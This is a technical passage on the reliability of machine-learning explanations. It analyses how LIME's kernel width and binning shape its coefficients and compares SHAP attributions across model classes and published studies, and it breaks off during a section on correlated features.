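Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Explaining the Explainer*, published the first theoretical analysis of LIME. They studied a simplified version without a penalty, in which the new rows follow a normal distribution and the weights depend on the actual distance to the explained row instead of the number of differing bins. For a linear model with slopes a_1, …, a_d, they proved that the coefficients settle down as the number of new rows grows. Their formula amounts to

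β_j = a_j × (average of x_j inside the explained value's bin − average of x_j outside it),

where both averages use the kernel weights.

The slope a_j is the model's partial derivative with respect to feature j, so each coefficient is proportional to that derivative. A feature the model ignores has zero slope and gets a zero coefficient. However, the bracketed factor differs between features. Garreau and von Luxburg explained the model 10x_1 − 10x_2 with a kernel width of 1 and got coefficients of about 11.4 and −4.1, although the slopes are equal in size. When they reduced the width to 0.53, the second feature disappeared from the explanation, while the first kept a clearly non-zero coefficient.

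This happens because the kernel shifts the samples. If a feature has mean μ and standard deviation σ in the new rows, and the explained value is ξ, the weighted samples follow a normal distribution centred on

(ν²μ + σ²ξ) / (ν² + σ²).

This centre is close to ξ when the kernel is narrow and moves towards μ as the kernel widens. If the centre is exactly in the middle of the bin, the samples inside and outside the bin have the same average, so the coefficient is zero whatever the slope.

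Suppose a feature has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and its value in the explained row is 0.5. This value falls in the third quartile bin, which runs from 0 to 0.67 and has its midpoint at 0.34. If the model is a straight line with slope 1, the formula gives a coefficient of +0.13 at width 1, zero at width 0.69 and −0.11 at width 0.5. At width 0.5, a user would wrongly conclude that raising the feature lowers the prediction.

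### The default version: bins instead of width

*Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) analyses the software's default procedure, again without the penalty. The researchers found that the penalty makes almost no difference with 5,000 rows and a normal width. They write the default width as √(0.75d) for d columns, about 15% wider than in the documentation, but their results hold for any width.

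For any bounded model, their formula can be rearranged as

β_j = average output with x_j in its own bin − average output with x_j in another bin.

The averages are over the new rows, and the kernel weights determine how much the values of the other features count. If a model never uses feature j, the two averages are equal and the coefficient is zero, apart from sampling noise. LIME, like marginal SHAP, therefore gives no credit to the unused size column in the two rent models.

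The formula also limits how much two models' explanations can differ. If the models' outputs never differ by more than one percentage point, neither average can differ by more than one point, so no coefficient can differ by more than two. Garreau and von Luxburg prove a looser bound of this kind. But the outputs must be this close on every row LIME might create, including impossible flats, so two models with similar accuracy on real data may not meet the condition.

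For a linear model, the kernel width does not affect LIME's coefficients, but the choice of bins can still reduce a feature's coefficient to zero. Each coefficient is the slope times the difference between the feature's mean in the bin containing the explained value and the average of its means in the other bins. Suppose a feature has slope 1, its values are spread evenly from −10 to 10, and it equals 1 in the row being explained. With four bins, the bin means are −7.5, −2.5, 2.5 and 7.5, and the coefficient is 2.5 − (−2.5/3) = 3.33. With five bins, the value falls in the middle bin, whose mean is 0, and the coefficient is 0. In a similar simulation with ten features, Garreau and von Luxburg saw all ten coefficients drop to nearly zero when they switched from four bins to five.

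The software offers deciles as a standard option, but not five bins. Suppose feature A has slope 1 and value 9, and feature B has slope 4 and value 1, with both features spread evenly from −10 to 10. With quartiles, A gets an attribution of 10 and B gets 13.3. With deciles, A gets 10 and B gets 4.4. The leading feature changes from B to A, although the model, the row and the kernel width are the same.

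Binning also gives all rows in the same set of bins the same explanation, apart from noise, even if the model's predictions for them differ. Crossing a bin edge can change the explanation abruptly. With quartile bins, feature B gets −13.3 if its value is −0.1 and +13.3 if its value is 0.1.

### The same kernel width for a tree and a straight line

If users turn binning off, LIME fits a line to the feature values themselves. The kernel width then affects the attributions for a tree very differently from those for a linear model.

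Suppose a tree has one split and outputs 1 if x is above 0 and 0 otherwise. We can explain its prediction at x = 1 by drawing samples from a normal distribution centred on 1 with standard deviation σ and fitting an ordinary regression line to the tree's outputs. σ acts as the kernel width, because sampling evenly over a very wide range and weighting the samples with a normal kernel would give the same line.

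The slope of a regression line is the covariance of x and the output, divided by the variance of x. Write x = 1 + σz, where z is a standard normal variable with density φ. The output is 1 when z is above −1/σ, so the covariance is

σ × ∫ z φ(z) dz from −1/σ to infinity = σ φ(1/σ).

Dividing by the variance σ² gives

slope = φ(1/σ) / σ.

For a linear model with slope 0.2, the fitted line is the model itself at any width:

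| Width | One-split tree | Linear model |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.0005 | 0.2 |
| 1 | 0.242 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 0.126 | 0.2 |

At width 0.25, almost no samples reach the split, so the tree appears to ignore x. At width 1, x appears to matter more in the tree than in the linear model, and at width 3 it appears to matter less. LIME's slope for the tree is largest when the width equals the distance to the split.

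All three values are correct. The tree is flat at x = 1, so a slope near zero describes small changes, while the wider kernels pick up the jump further away. But if a user applies one width to both models and finds that the tree relies more on x, that result reflects the distance to the split as much as the models themselves. Kernel width can also change the order of two features within one model. For a model that adds this tree to 0.2 × x_2, feature 2 ranks first at width 0.25, feature 1 at width 1, and feature 2 again at width 3.

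The effect is weaker for ensembles with many small steps. If the steps are much closer together than the kernel is wide, the fitted line follows their overall trend and hardly changes with the kernel width.

### When the width matters with binning

As with the linear model, the kernel width doesn't affect the coefficient for a one-split tree on a single feature under the default binning. For example, the tree might output 1 above the median and 0 below it. If the explained value is in the top quartile, the output is 1 in that bin and averages 1/3 over the other three, so the coefficient is 2/3. The width also has no effect for any additive model, in which each feature contributes separately, because the other features add the same amount to both averages.

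The width matters again once features interact, as they do in most trees deeper than one split. The sickness score from Lundberg and Lee is a small example: 2 with both fever and cough, 5 with either one alone and 0 with neither. Suppose half of all patients have each symptom, and let q = exp(−1 / 2ν²) be the factor by which changing one symptom reduces a row's weight. For a patient with both symptoms, each coefficient is

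(2 + 5q) / (1 + q) − 5 / (1 + q) = (5q − 3) / (1 + q),

which is negative if q is below 0.6.

| Kernel width | Coefficient of each symptom |
|---|---|
| 0.75 | −0.67 |
| 0.90 | −0.20 |
| 1.06 (Python default for two columns) | +0.13 |
| 1.41 | +0.50 |
| very large | +1.00 |

The width of 1.41 is the square root of two, and *LIME and Neighborhood* gives the square root of the number of features as the default width in LIME's R version. The two versions' defaults would produce different coefficients even if the versions were otherwise identical.

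Sign changes also occur on real data. Garreau and von Luxburg found one in the coefficients for a kernel regression on wine data as they varied the width. In *Regional Explanations*, Amoukou and Brunel (2026) trained a random forest on 80% of the German Credit dataset and explained its predictions for the rest. When they halved the width from the median distance between rows, a common rule of thumb, about 20% of the coefficients changed sign. That figure includes small coefficients, and sampling noise alone can flip a coefficient near zero, so it probably overstates how often a user would see a leading feature's coefficient change sign.

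Garreau and von Luxburg recommend a large width because the coefficients stabilise as the width grows. At very small widths, nearly all the weights approach zero, and the ridge penalty pulls every coefficient to zero. But with a large width, the explanation describes the model's average behaviour over the whole table.

### Credit for features the model doesn't use locally

LIME gives a coefficient of zero to a feature that the model never uses, but it may give a nonzero coefficient to a feature that the model uses only in regions that don't contain the row being explained. Amoukou and Brunel test this with a function of six independent features, each spread evenly between −1 and 1. The function equals x_1 + x_2 if x_6 is at most 0, and x_3 + x_4 otherwise, so a small change in x_3 or x_4 doesn't affect the output for a row with a negative x_6.

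With six columns and the default settings, the new rows on the explained row's side of the switch carry 52% of the total weight. The coefficients of x_1 and x_2 are therefore 0.52 times what they would be if the function were x_1 + x_2 everywhere, and those of x_3 and x_4 are 0.48 times what they would be if it were x_3 + x_4 everywhere. As a result, LIME barely distinguishes x_1 and x_2, the features the function uses for this row, from x_3 and x_4.

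The experimental results match this calculation. Leaving x_6 aside, Amoukou and Brunel checked whether the two features with the largest attributions were the two in use. Of the features LIME ranked in the top two, 53% were in use, while picking two of the four at random would average 50%. They report a lower figure, 41%, for Shapley values. That is hard to explain, because the exact Shapley values of this function are three quarters of x_1 and x_2 but only one quarter of x_3 and x_4, which should identify the right features more often than not. The criticism still applies to both methods, since neither gives the inactive features zero attribution.

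A narrower kernel would make LIME more local. At width 0.5 instead of the default 1.84, the rows on the correct side of the switch would carry 81% of the weight. But the combined weight of the 5,000 new rows would be only about 9, down from 2,600, so the coefficients would be very noisy and the ridge penalty would shrink them by about a third.

Garreau and von Luxburg describe a related problem with a tree trained on a function that is flat except for one bump. When they explained points far from the bump, LIME still gave the first feature a large coefficient if the point and the bump were in the same bin for that feature. The kernel only counts how many features lie in a different bin, so a distant bump counts as near if it shares enough bins with the point. This happens less often when there are many features, and the problem is then less visible.

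### Robust explanations or smoothed ones?

If LIME averages over so much of the table, it may give accurate models similar explanations even when they behave differently. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (Spieker, Betten and Gotlieb, 2026) provides some evidence on this. Metamorphic testing is a way to test software when the correct output is unknown, by checking relations that should hold between several outputs. For example, changing a highly ranked feature should move the prediction more than changing a low-ranked one.

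The researchers trained 85 models from six families on each of two datasets: Californian house prices, with 8 features, and quality scores of 1,599 red wines, with 11. The Rashomon set contained every model whose mean squared error was within 15% of the best. For the houses this left 16 models, all of them boosted trees. For the wines it left 27, of which 16 were forests of randomised trees and 11 were boosted trees. The researchers explained 50 test rows per dataset with SHAP and LIME and compared all pairs of models:

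| | Houses, SHAP | Houses, LIME | Wine, SHAP | Wine, LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs with different top features | 10% | 3% | 12% | under 1% |
| Of these, pairs whose sensitivities don't match the difference | 76% | 72% | 66% | too few to measure |
| Of pairs with the same top feature, those that respond in opposite directions | 1% | 2% | 14% | 14% |

LIME's explanations clearly varied less than SHAP's, which could be a strength, judging by the second row of the table. If two models have different top features, each model should be more sensitive to its own top feature than the other model is. Under SHAP, this was not the case for most of the pairs that disagreed, so Spieker and colleagues suspect that many of the differences come from the explainer and not from the models. LIME's rankings also matched the models' measured sensitivities slightly better, with an average rank correlation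 of 0.71 for LIME and 0.63 for SHAP on the houses, and 0.31 and 0.29 on the wines.

However, these tests add a fixed amount to a feature and record the change in the prediction, which measures something close to a slope. A SHAP value also depends on how far the feature is from its average, so SHAP values can be correct and still fail these tests. LIME's default coefficients also depend on the feature's value, but only through the bin it falls in.

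The last row suggests smoothing. On the wine data, LIME gave nearly every pair of models the same top feature, yet in 14% of cases changing that feature moved the two predictions in opposite directions. The share was the same for SHAP among the pairs to which it gave the same top feature, so this problem isn't unique to LIME. But a user who saw LIME's almost perfect agreement would have had no sign of the problem.

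LIME's default procedure causes smoothing whatever the data. For example, suppose the feature is again spread evenly from −10 to 10, and one model is linear with slope 1 while the other is a tree that outputs the mean of each quartile bin (−7.5, −2.5, 2.5 or 7.5). LIME gives both models a coefficient of 3.33 at x = 1, and their coefficients are equal everywhere else too. Yet raising x from 1 to 2 raises the linear model's output by 1 and leaves the tree's unchanged. Marginal SHAP distinguishes the two models, with attributions at x = 1 of 1 for the linear model and 2.5 for the tree.

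LIME still shows some differences between models. For example, it would distinguish the rent model that uses square metres from the one that uses square feet. So when LIME gives many accurate models the same top feature, this is reasonable evidence that they all depend on that feature on average, but weak evidence that they respond to it in the same way near the explained row.

Spieker and colleagues leave open whether one feature really dominated in their data or LIME made the models look alike. Both may be true, and two datasets with 50 explained rows each aren't enough to distinguish these explanations, especially as the housing models all belonged to one family. Repeating the comparison with deciles and several kernel widths would help. If the agreement between models disappeared as the explanations became more local, while repeated runs on each model stayed stable, LIME's smoothing would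 be the likelier cause.

### What the variants stabilise

LIME's random rows add noise, so two runs on the same model and input can give different coefficients. The simplest remedy is to create more rows. Several variants go further, and Amoukou and Brunel cite three of them:

- S-LIME keeps adding rows until a statistical test indicates that the choice of features is unlikely to change.
- DLIME replaces the random rows with real training rows from a cluster close to the explained one, so repeated runs give the same result.
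- OptiLIME searches for a kernel width that keeps the coefficients stable while the surrogate still fits the model well.

A fourth variant, BayLIME, which the visualime package implements, combines the regression with prior knowledge about the coefficients.

These methods mainly reduce the variation between runs on one model, which is different from making explanations comparable across models. S-LIME can estimate the sickness score's coefficient very precisely, but the coefficient will still be negative at width 0.90 and positive at the default width. OptiLIME may choose a different width for each model, so part of the difference between two explanations could come from the widths. Using the same BayLIME prior for every model makes their explanations more similar, which adds another form of smoothing. DLIME uses real rows, so it doesn't query models on flats that cannot exist, but it needs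 enough training rows near the explained one.

When comparing two models, it helps to give LIME the same training table, bins and random seed for both, and to repeat the comparison at several kernel widths. A difference that keeps its sign across widths is more likely to come from the models than one that appears only at the default width.

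## How attributions differ between model classes trained on the same data

In the comparison by Spieker and colleagues, every model accurate enough for the Rashomon set was an ensemble of trees. Comparing models from different classes is a harder test of Claim 3, that accurate models trained on the same data get about the same result. Attributions can only reflect patterns that the model's class can represent, and a linear model can represent far fewer patterns than boosted trees or a neural network.

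### An interaction that a linear model misses

Suppose an outcome follows the function x_1 + 0.8·x_3 + x_2·x_3, where the three features are independent and each has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. A large enough tree ensemble or neural network can approximate this function as closely as we like. A linear model can't represent the product x_2·x_3. Because the product is uncorrelated with each feature, the best linear fit is x_1 + 0.8·x_3.

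For the input (1, 1, 1), SHAP splits the product equally between features 2 and 3:

| Model | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| true function | 1 | 0.5 | 1.3 | 2.8 |
| best linear fit | 1 | 0 | 0.8 | 1.8 |

Feature 3 has the largest attribution in the flexible model, while feature 1 has the largest in the linear one. More data wouldn't change this, because the linear model is already the best possible linear fit. Switching between marginal and conditional SHAP wouldn't change it either, because the two are equal when features are independent.

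With a decision threshold of zero, both models classify this input as positive. If the features are normally distributed, the models give the same classification for about 85% of inputs. But their attributions for feature 3 have opposite signs whenever x_2 is below −1.6, which happens for about 5% of inputs.

Global importance rankings do not show these differences. With normally distributed features, the global importances of features 1, 2 and 3 are 0.80, 0.32 and 0.66 for the true function and 0.80, 0 and 0.64 for the linear fit. Both models rank the features in the order 1, 3, 2, so a researcher who compared only global rankings would report perfect agreement.

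An interaction strong enough to change the explanation also tends to make the linear model less accurate. In this example, the linear model explains only 62% of the variance in the outcome, so it would hardly belong to a Rashomon set with the true function. If we multiply the interaction by a constant c, the leading feature at (1, 1, 1) changes only when c exceeds 0.4, and at c = 0.4 the linear model misses about 9% of the variance. But noise can make such a loss hard to notice. If the outcome also contains random noise with a variance of 10, the linear model's mean squared error is then only 1.6% higher than the true function's, and many developers would regard the two models as equally good.

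### A comparison on 24 datasets

Thackshanaramana tested claim 3 on 24 public datasets with 4 to 856 features. The models were logistic regression, a random forest and three kinds of boosted trees (XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost), all with default settings. The comparison used only the 9,351 test cases for which all five models predicted the same label, 68.3% of cases on average. For each case, the SHAP explanations were compared between all ten pairs of models, which gave 93,510 comparisons.

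| Models compared | Mean rank correlation |
|---|---|
| two kinds of boosted trees | 0.71 to 0.73 |
| boosted trees and random forest | 0.59 to 0.61 |
| any tree model and logistic regression | 0.40 to 0.43 |

Across all comparisons, the rank correlation between attributions averaged 0.676 for two tree models and 0.415 for a tree model and logistic regression. Two tree models agreed significantly more than a tree model and logistic regression in 23 of the 24 datasets. The rank correlation was below 0.5 in 35.4% of all comparisons and below 0.3 in 18.0%. The share below 0.5 was 12.3% for a banknote dataset with four features and 61.4% for a text dataset with 856 features.

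The two models' top three features also differed by at least one in 76.8% of comparisons, though swapping the third and fourth features is enough to cause this. In 8.0% of comparisons, the two lists had no features in common. In a separate test on census data, Thackshanaramana explained 200 income predictions on which XGBoost and logistic regression agreed. The leading features were usually marital status, relationship and occupation for XGBoost, but education, sex and age for logistic regression. An auditor looking for sex discrimination would have a reason to investigate the logistic regression model but might pass the XGBoost model.

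Logistic regression was typical of linear models. Attributions from six linear models with different loss functions and penalties had correlations of 0.76 to 0.83 with each other and 0.39 to 0.47 with those from the tree models.

### How much of the gap comes from the models

Thackshanaramana used TreeSHAP for the tree models and KernelSHAP for logistic regression, so the algorithm changes along with the model only in comparisons between a tree model and logistic regression. Lamens and Bajorath found with molecular models that changing the algorithm can alter attributions more than changing the model. Thackshanaramana doesn't report which variant of TreeSHAP ran or whether all the attributions used the same output scale. The choice of variant or a difference in scale could lower the agreement between the two classes.

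KernelSHAP also used only 1,000 samples per explanation, which is very few for a dataset with 856 features. Repeated runs on the same model had an average variance of only 0.007, compared with 0.145 between models. But Thackshanaramana doesn't report this variance by number of features, so sampling noise may account for some of the low agreement on wide datasets, where the correlation between tree models and logistic regression fell to 0.287. This problem was avoidable, since SHAP values for a linear model have an exact formula.

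Thackshanaramana required equal labels but not equal scores, so two models' attributions could have different totals. Logistic regression was also less accurate, averaging 79.2% compared with 81.8% to 82.7% for the tree models, so it would often fall outside a Rashomon set with a margin of one percentage point. Some of the disagreement is therefore between a good model and a slightly worse one, which claim 3 doesn't rule out.

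Rank correlation can also suggest that two explanations agree when their top features differ. In Thackshanaramana's example, XGBoost and logistic regression both rate a defendant as likely to reoffend. Under XGBoost, prior convictions get 38% of the credit, followed by age, charge degree, juvenile felonies and sex. Under logistic regression, age gets 42%, followed by prior convictions, sex, charge degree and race. The paper reports a rank correlation of 0.30, but the standard formula gives about 0.66 for these six features. At 0.66, the explanations wouldn't meet the paper's threshold for substantial disagreement, a correlation below 0.5, even though the defendant would be given a different main reason under each model.

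LIME helps separate some of these effects because it treats all models the same way. On five of the datasets, LIME's explanations had a correlation of 0.658 between tree models and 0.580 between tree models and logistic regression, a gap of 0.078 compared with 0.261 for SHAP. Agreement among tree models was almost the same with both methods, but agreement between tree models and logistic regression was much higher with LIME, as we would expect if mixing two SHAP algorithms had caused part of the original gap. This evidence is only suggestive, because LIME also smooths over differences between models and the five datasets all had 20 features or fewer.

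### Retraining as a baseline

To show that random variation in training couldn't explain the gap between model classes, Thackshanaramana trained XGBoost repeatedly with different random seeds on 20 datasets, keeping the training and test rows fixed. Explanations from different seeds had a rank correlation of exactly 1.000 every time, while the correlation between XGBoost and logistic regression explanations averaged 0.369 on the same splits. Thackshanaramana presents this as the central result.

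The perfect score is probably an artefact. By default, XGBoost uses every row and column for each tree, so changing the seed has no effect. With those settings, the experiment compares a model with an exact copy of itself. It still shows that XGBoost and logistic regression get different explanations, but it does not measure how much ordinary retraining would change the explanations for either model.

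A second experiment added neural networks and gives a more useful baseline:

| Models compared | Mean rank correlation | Comparisons below 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| two linear models | 0.827 | 6.7% |
| two tree models | 0.717 | 10.0% |
| two neural networks | 0.552 | 34.4% |
| linear model and tree model | 0.525 | 40.1% |
| neural network and tree model | 0.509 | 48.8% |
| linear model and neural network | 0.509 | 46.9% |

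Agreement was higher within each class than across classes, but two neural networks agreed only slightly more than a linear model and a tree model did. One can therefore infer a lot about two models' explanations from their shared class if the models are linear, but rather little if they are neural networks. Thackshanaramana acknowledges that model class doesn't neatly explain the result for neural networks.

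In *An Empirical Evaluation of the Rashomon Effect in Explainable Machine Learning*, Müller, Toborek and colleagues (2023) found large differences between the explanations of networks with the same design. They trained 100 networks on each of three tabular datasets and 20 on a set of news articles. The networks for each dataset saw the same data in the same order and differed only in their random starting weights. The researchers kept the networks within 5% of the best accuracy and compared explanations only where two networks predicted the same label. The networks' output probabilities were almost indistinguishable, but their KernelSHAP and LIME explanations ranged from very similar to very different.

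Müller and colleagues also found that networks trained in this way needed different numbers of samples before repeated explanations became consistent. The defaults in Captum, the software they used, were too low for many of these networks. A researcher who uses one setting for all models may therefore get noisier explanations for some than for others.

### Does the gap disappear with more data?

Thackshanaramana also presents a theorem. It states that if the true function contains at least one interaction, two tree models agree more with each other than a tree model agrees with a linear one, however much data there is. The proof has four steps:

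1. In a linear model, a feature's SHAP value doesn't depend on the other features.
2. In a tree model that has learned an interaction, it does.
3. As the data grow, all tree models approach the same function, so their explanations converge.
4. The linear model approaches the best linear fit instead, so its ranking stays different for some inputs.

The three-feature example illustrates this argument, which is convincing for a linear model and a flexible one but doesn't extend to two flexible classes. The theorem makes an exception for classes that can approximate the same functions, which is why, as Thackshanaramana explains, it predicts no lasting gap between two neural networks. But deep enough trees and large enough networks can approximate the same functions, so the exception should also cover a tree model and a network. Thackshanaramana instead counts their low correlation of 0.509 as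 support for the theorem. Limited data, differences between training runs or the mix of algorithms are more likely causes. If the features are correlated, marginal SHAP can also pick up differences in how the two models extrapolate.

Other parts of the theorem are too strong. It says that a purely additive function, one without interactions, leaves no gap between linear and tree models, but curved effects can also make their attributions differ. Take the additive function x_1 + x_2², where x_2 is distributed symmetrically around zero with a variance of 1. The best linear fit ignores x_2. At x_2 = 2, SHAP gives x_2 an attribution of 3 under the true function and 0 under the linear fit.

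The paper also argues that almost every real table with correlated features contains an interaction, but correlated features need not interact. Size and number of rooms are correlated in most housing data, yet each can still add a fixed amount to the rent. The convergence step also assumes that SHAP values depend only on the function and the data, which is false for path-dependent TreeSHAP.

If two flexible model classes approach the same function, their explanations should become more similar as the training data grow. Poiret, Grigis and colleagues (2023), in *Can we Agree?*, tested this on five public datasets. For each dataset, they picked the three best of 17 types of model and trained them on subsets that started at 16 rows and repeatedly doubled. They compared each model's SHAP importances with a consensus, which was the average of the three models' importances at the largest subset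 size.

With fewer than 128 rows, the explanations varied too much to be reliable. On three datasets, they became more similar to the consensus as the subsets grew (correlations of 0.77 to 0.88). The exceptions were German Credit, because none of the models predicted well at any size, and a small dataset about students, because prediction was so easy that the models agreed almost from the start.

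Part of the convergence was inevitable, because each model's own final explanation makes up a third of the consensus. The three best models were also often of similar types, and for the reoffending data all three were boosted trees. The diabetes dataset offers the best test because its three models, a support vector machine, an ensemble of randomised trees and a Gaussian process, are all flexible but work very differently. Their explanations also converged. None of the comparisons included both a linear model and trees, so the results don't rule out a lasting gap between those two classes.

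Poiret and colleagues also found that, on very small samples, repeated versions of one model could give closely matching explanations while predicting badly, so a stable explanation can come from a model that has learned very little. As they added data, agreement first fell and then rose again.

### Flexible models that agree

Two studies from 2026 found close agreement between tree models and neural networks. In *A comparative analysis of machine learning models in SHAP analysis*, Lin and Fukuyama (2026) simulated 1,500 cases with ten features and three classes. The class depended mainly on the first two features and their product, while the other eight had small random effects. A decision tree classified 89% of the test cases correctly, XGBoost 94% and a neural network 96%. The first two features had the highest global importance in all three models.

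Lin and Fukuyama had designed the third class so that a case could belong to it in two ways, with the first feature positive and the second negative, or the reverse. When they grouped the cases by SHAP values, both subgroups appeared for all three models, so the agreement went beyond the ranking. The test favoured agreement, because the signal was strong and all three types of model can represent an interaction.

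Pratama and Tseng (2026), in *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, used real data on 32,581 loan applications to train four boosted-tree models and a neural network, then compared their global SHAP importances over 17 columns. On average, two models shared 8.6 of their top ten features, compared with 5.9 expected by chance. The models also ranked features in a similar order. Kendall's rank correlation (the share of feature pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order) averaged 0.78. The applicant's loan grade and the size of the loan relative to income were in the top three for all five models.

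In logistic regression, the largest positive coefficients belonged to the size of the loan relative to income, the interest rate and an earlier default. But in the ensemble of the five other models, the interest rate ranked 12th by SHAP importance and an earlier default 16th. Pratama and Tseng explain that the loan grade already reflects both, and that the ensemble could use the grade directly. However, this compares coefficients with SHAP values, and logistic regression was clearly the weaker model. Given a random defaulter and a random non-defaulter, it assigned the higher risk to the defaulter 87% of the time, compared with 95% for the ensemble.

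### One algorithm for every model

Balfaqih and Arief (2026), in *A Reliability Study of Explainable AI for Freight Mode Classification*, avoided mixing explanation algorithms by using the same version of KernelSHAP for six models: logistic regression, three neural networks of different sizes, a random forest and boosted trees. Their data covered 5,964 shipments of medical supplies, and the models predicted whether a shipment went by air or by land and sea. To reduce the effect of any single training run, they averaged each model's global feature importances over 20 rounds of training with different splits of the data.

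Correlations between the models' complete rankings of the 47 features ranged from 0.83 to 0.98, but most of those features barely mattered to any model. The models agreed less on the most important features. Their top-five lists had an average Jaccard index of only 0.44, which corresponds to about three shared features, and individual pairs of models shared between one and five.

The attributions fell into two groups that did not match the model classes. In logistic regression and the two smaller neural networks, the destination country and the type of product received much of the attribution. The largest network, like the tree ensembles, emphasised quantity, unit price, weight and value. The smallest network had a single layer of two units and the largest had three layers of 64, so they differed greatly in what they could represent. This fits the idea that a model's explanation depends more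 on its flexibility than on its class.

Balfaqih and Arief also checked whether each model used the features that its explanation ranked highest. Replacing the top five SHAP features with their averages changed the predicted probability by 18.3 percentage points, compared with 4.7 for five random features. The result was similar when they drew replacement values from the data instead. The top-ranked features therefore mattered to their own models, so much of the disagreement between explanations probably reflects real differences between the models. But the test doesn't show that the order within the top five was right.

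Accuracy ranged from 83.3% for the smallest network to 86.8% for the random forest, and the models that relied more on quantity and price were more accurate. A strict Rashomon set might therefore exclude the models that relied more on the destination. The models could still agree on individual shipments. In the one case that Balfaqih and Arief show in detail, a delivery of test kits to Nigeria, all six models predicted air freight with near certainty and gave the destination the largest positive attribution.

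### Small datasets and agreement by chance

Salih and colleagues compared four classifiers on 1,500 people from the UK Biobank, a large health study: a decision tree, logistic regression, boosted trees and a support vector machine. The models used ten features to identify people who had had a heart attack, with similar accuracy. Salih and colleagues report that SHAP gave all four models the same top three features and that the order of the other seven varied. However, they rank body mass index third for the boosted trees and last for both the decision tree and logistic regression, and if that is right, the four models can share at most two of their top three features.

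They also used LIME to explain the predictions for one person. Alcohol consumption counted towards a prediction of heart attack in logistic regression and the support vector machine, but against it in the two tree models. Body mass index and neighbourhood deprivation counted towards it only in the boosted trees. The four models gave this person different probabilities of a heart attack. A single case can't show how often such reversals occur.

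For a second example, Salih and colleagues used answers from 500 airline passengers and reported the full SHAP ranking of 22 features for each of four models. Correlations between the rankings range from 0.38, for logistic regression and the boosted trees, to 0.65, for logistic regression and the support vector machine. The two tree models have the same top five features in a different order. Online boarding, travel class and cleanliness are in the top five for all four models. The boosted trees were the most accurate, at 91%, while the others scored 84% to 86%.

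Datasets with very few features need more care, because rankings can look similar by chance. Mahdian, Ender and Pardy (2026) studied one such dataset in *Cross-Model Consistency of Feature Importance in Electrospinning*. Electrospinning uses an electric field to draw a polymer solution into thin fibres. They trained 21 models from five families on 96 experiments to predict fibre thickness from four settings. The solution's concentration ranked first in every model, which fits the known physics.

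Mahdian and colleagues describe the overall agreement as moderate, with a mean rank correlation of 0.584 and an average overlap of 0.778 between the top three features. But all models ranked concentration first, and if each had ordered the other three features at random, the expected rank correlation would have been 0.6 and the expected overlap 7/9, or 0.778. Some related models agreed more than others, but on average the models agreed about the other three features no more than chance would produce. The study also mixed TreeSHAP with KernelSHAP, and the linear models and neural networks predicted less accurately than the tree ensembles.

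### A feature that earns credit from its encoding

Flexibility can also cause the opposite problem, where a model credits a feature that carries no useful information. *Benchmarking Machine-Learning Classifiers for Neoantigen Immunogenicity Prediction* (González, 2026) compares classifiers that predict which mutated protein fragments from tumours provoke an immune response. Developers of personalised cancer vaccines need such predictions to choose their targets. The data contained 199 fragments, and the features included each fragment's source gene and its HLA allele, the variant of the molecule that displays the fragment on the cell surface.

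González compared SHAP attributions across twelve families of models. In every model that had a separate weight for each gene, including the linear models, the gene received between 68.7% and 81.7% of the total SHAP value. In the tree-based models it received at most 3.7%. Retraining without one feature at a time showed that the tree-based models' low attributions were correct, because the gene was dispensable, whereas every family became less accurate without the HLA allele.

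González then assigned the gene labels to the fragments at random and repeated the SHAP analysis. The random labels received as much attribution as the real ones. There were 173 genes for 199 fragments, so at least 147 genes occurred only once. A model with one weight per gene can use those weights to memorise single fragments, whereas a tree gains little from a split that separates one fragment from the rest. The linear models were also the most accurate, so a researcher who explained only the most accurate model would have named the wrong feature.

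### Comparing the studies

Bamodu, Nezam and Chung (2026), in *Explainable machine learning for breast cancer prediction in resource-constrained settings*, report some of the highest agreement between models, but their SHAP comparison covers only three tree ensembles. All three had the same top three features. The comparison excluded logistic regression, the most accurate of the eight models they trained, so it can't show that the leading features are independent of the model class. Even among the tree ensembles, one measure of the smoothness of cell nuclei ranked 9th, 10th and 20th.

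| Study | Models compared | Rows and features | Agreement between SHAP rankings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thackshanaramana | four tree models, logistic regression | 24 datasets | 0.415 across classes, 0.676 among trees |
| Balfaqih and Arief | logistic regression, three networks, two tree ensembles | 5,964 rows, 47 features | 0.83 to 0.98; about three of the top five shared |
| Salih and colleagues, airline data | logistic regression, support vector machine, two tree models | 500 rows, 22 features | 0.38 to 0.65; three of the top five shared by all |
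| Mahdian and colleagues | 21 models from five families | 96 rows, 4 features | 0.584; same leading feature |
| Pratama and Tseng | four boosted-tree models, one network | 32,581 rows, 17 features | 0.78 (Kendall); 8.6 of the top ten shared |
| Bamodu and colleagues | three tree ensembles | 569 rows, 30 features | 0.67 to 0.86; same top three |
| González | twelve families | 199 rows, 7 features | opposite views of the source gene |

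The correlations in the table aren't directly comparable. Thackshanaramana compared explanations of single predictions, while the other studies compared global importances, which can agree even when many individual explanations don't. This difference alone could account for much of the gap between 0.415 and the 0.83 or more in the freight data. The studies also differ in the number of features, which affects rank correlations.

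Different models tend to have the same leading feature when one feature dominates the outcome, as concentration does in the fibre experiments. Attributions are also similar between flexible models trained on plenty of data, as in the loan study. They differ most between a linear model and a flexible one, or when a dataset has almost as many categories as rows. In those cases, switching to another model of similar accuracy is likely to change some of the main reasons for the predictions.

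## Correlated features and retraining: how training divides the credit

Two models of the same class can also get different attributions, even if they are equally accurate. This happens when features carry overlapping information and some part of the training varies, such as the random seed or the sample of rows. The learning algorithm divides the shared signal among the overlapping features, and small differences in training can determine which feature gets the larger share.

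### What each learner does with near-duplicates

Suppose two features, each with a variance of 1, have a correlation of 0.99. In one training sample of 1,000 rows, feature 1 has a covariance of 1.00 with the outcome and feature 2 has one of 0.995. In a second sample the two numbers are swapped, which sampling noise could easily cause. Three kinds of linear regression then give these coefficients:

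| Method | First sample: features 1 and 2 | Second sample: features 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|
| least squares | 0.75 and 0.25 | 0.25 and 0.75 |
| lasso | 0.50 and 0 | 0 and 0.50 |
| ridge | 0.41 and 0.40 | 0.40 and 0.41 |

Ridge penalises the squares of the coefficients, and since two coefficients of 0.4 have a smaller sum of squares than a single one of 0.8, it shares the weight. The lasso penalises absolute values, so sharing saves nothing, and here it keeps only the feature with the slight lead. (The penalty in the example is 0.5 times the sum of absolute coefficients, added to half the mean squared error. With any weaker penalty, the lasso would keep both features.)

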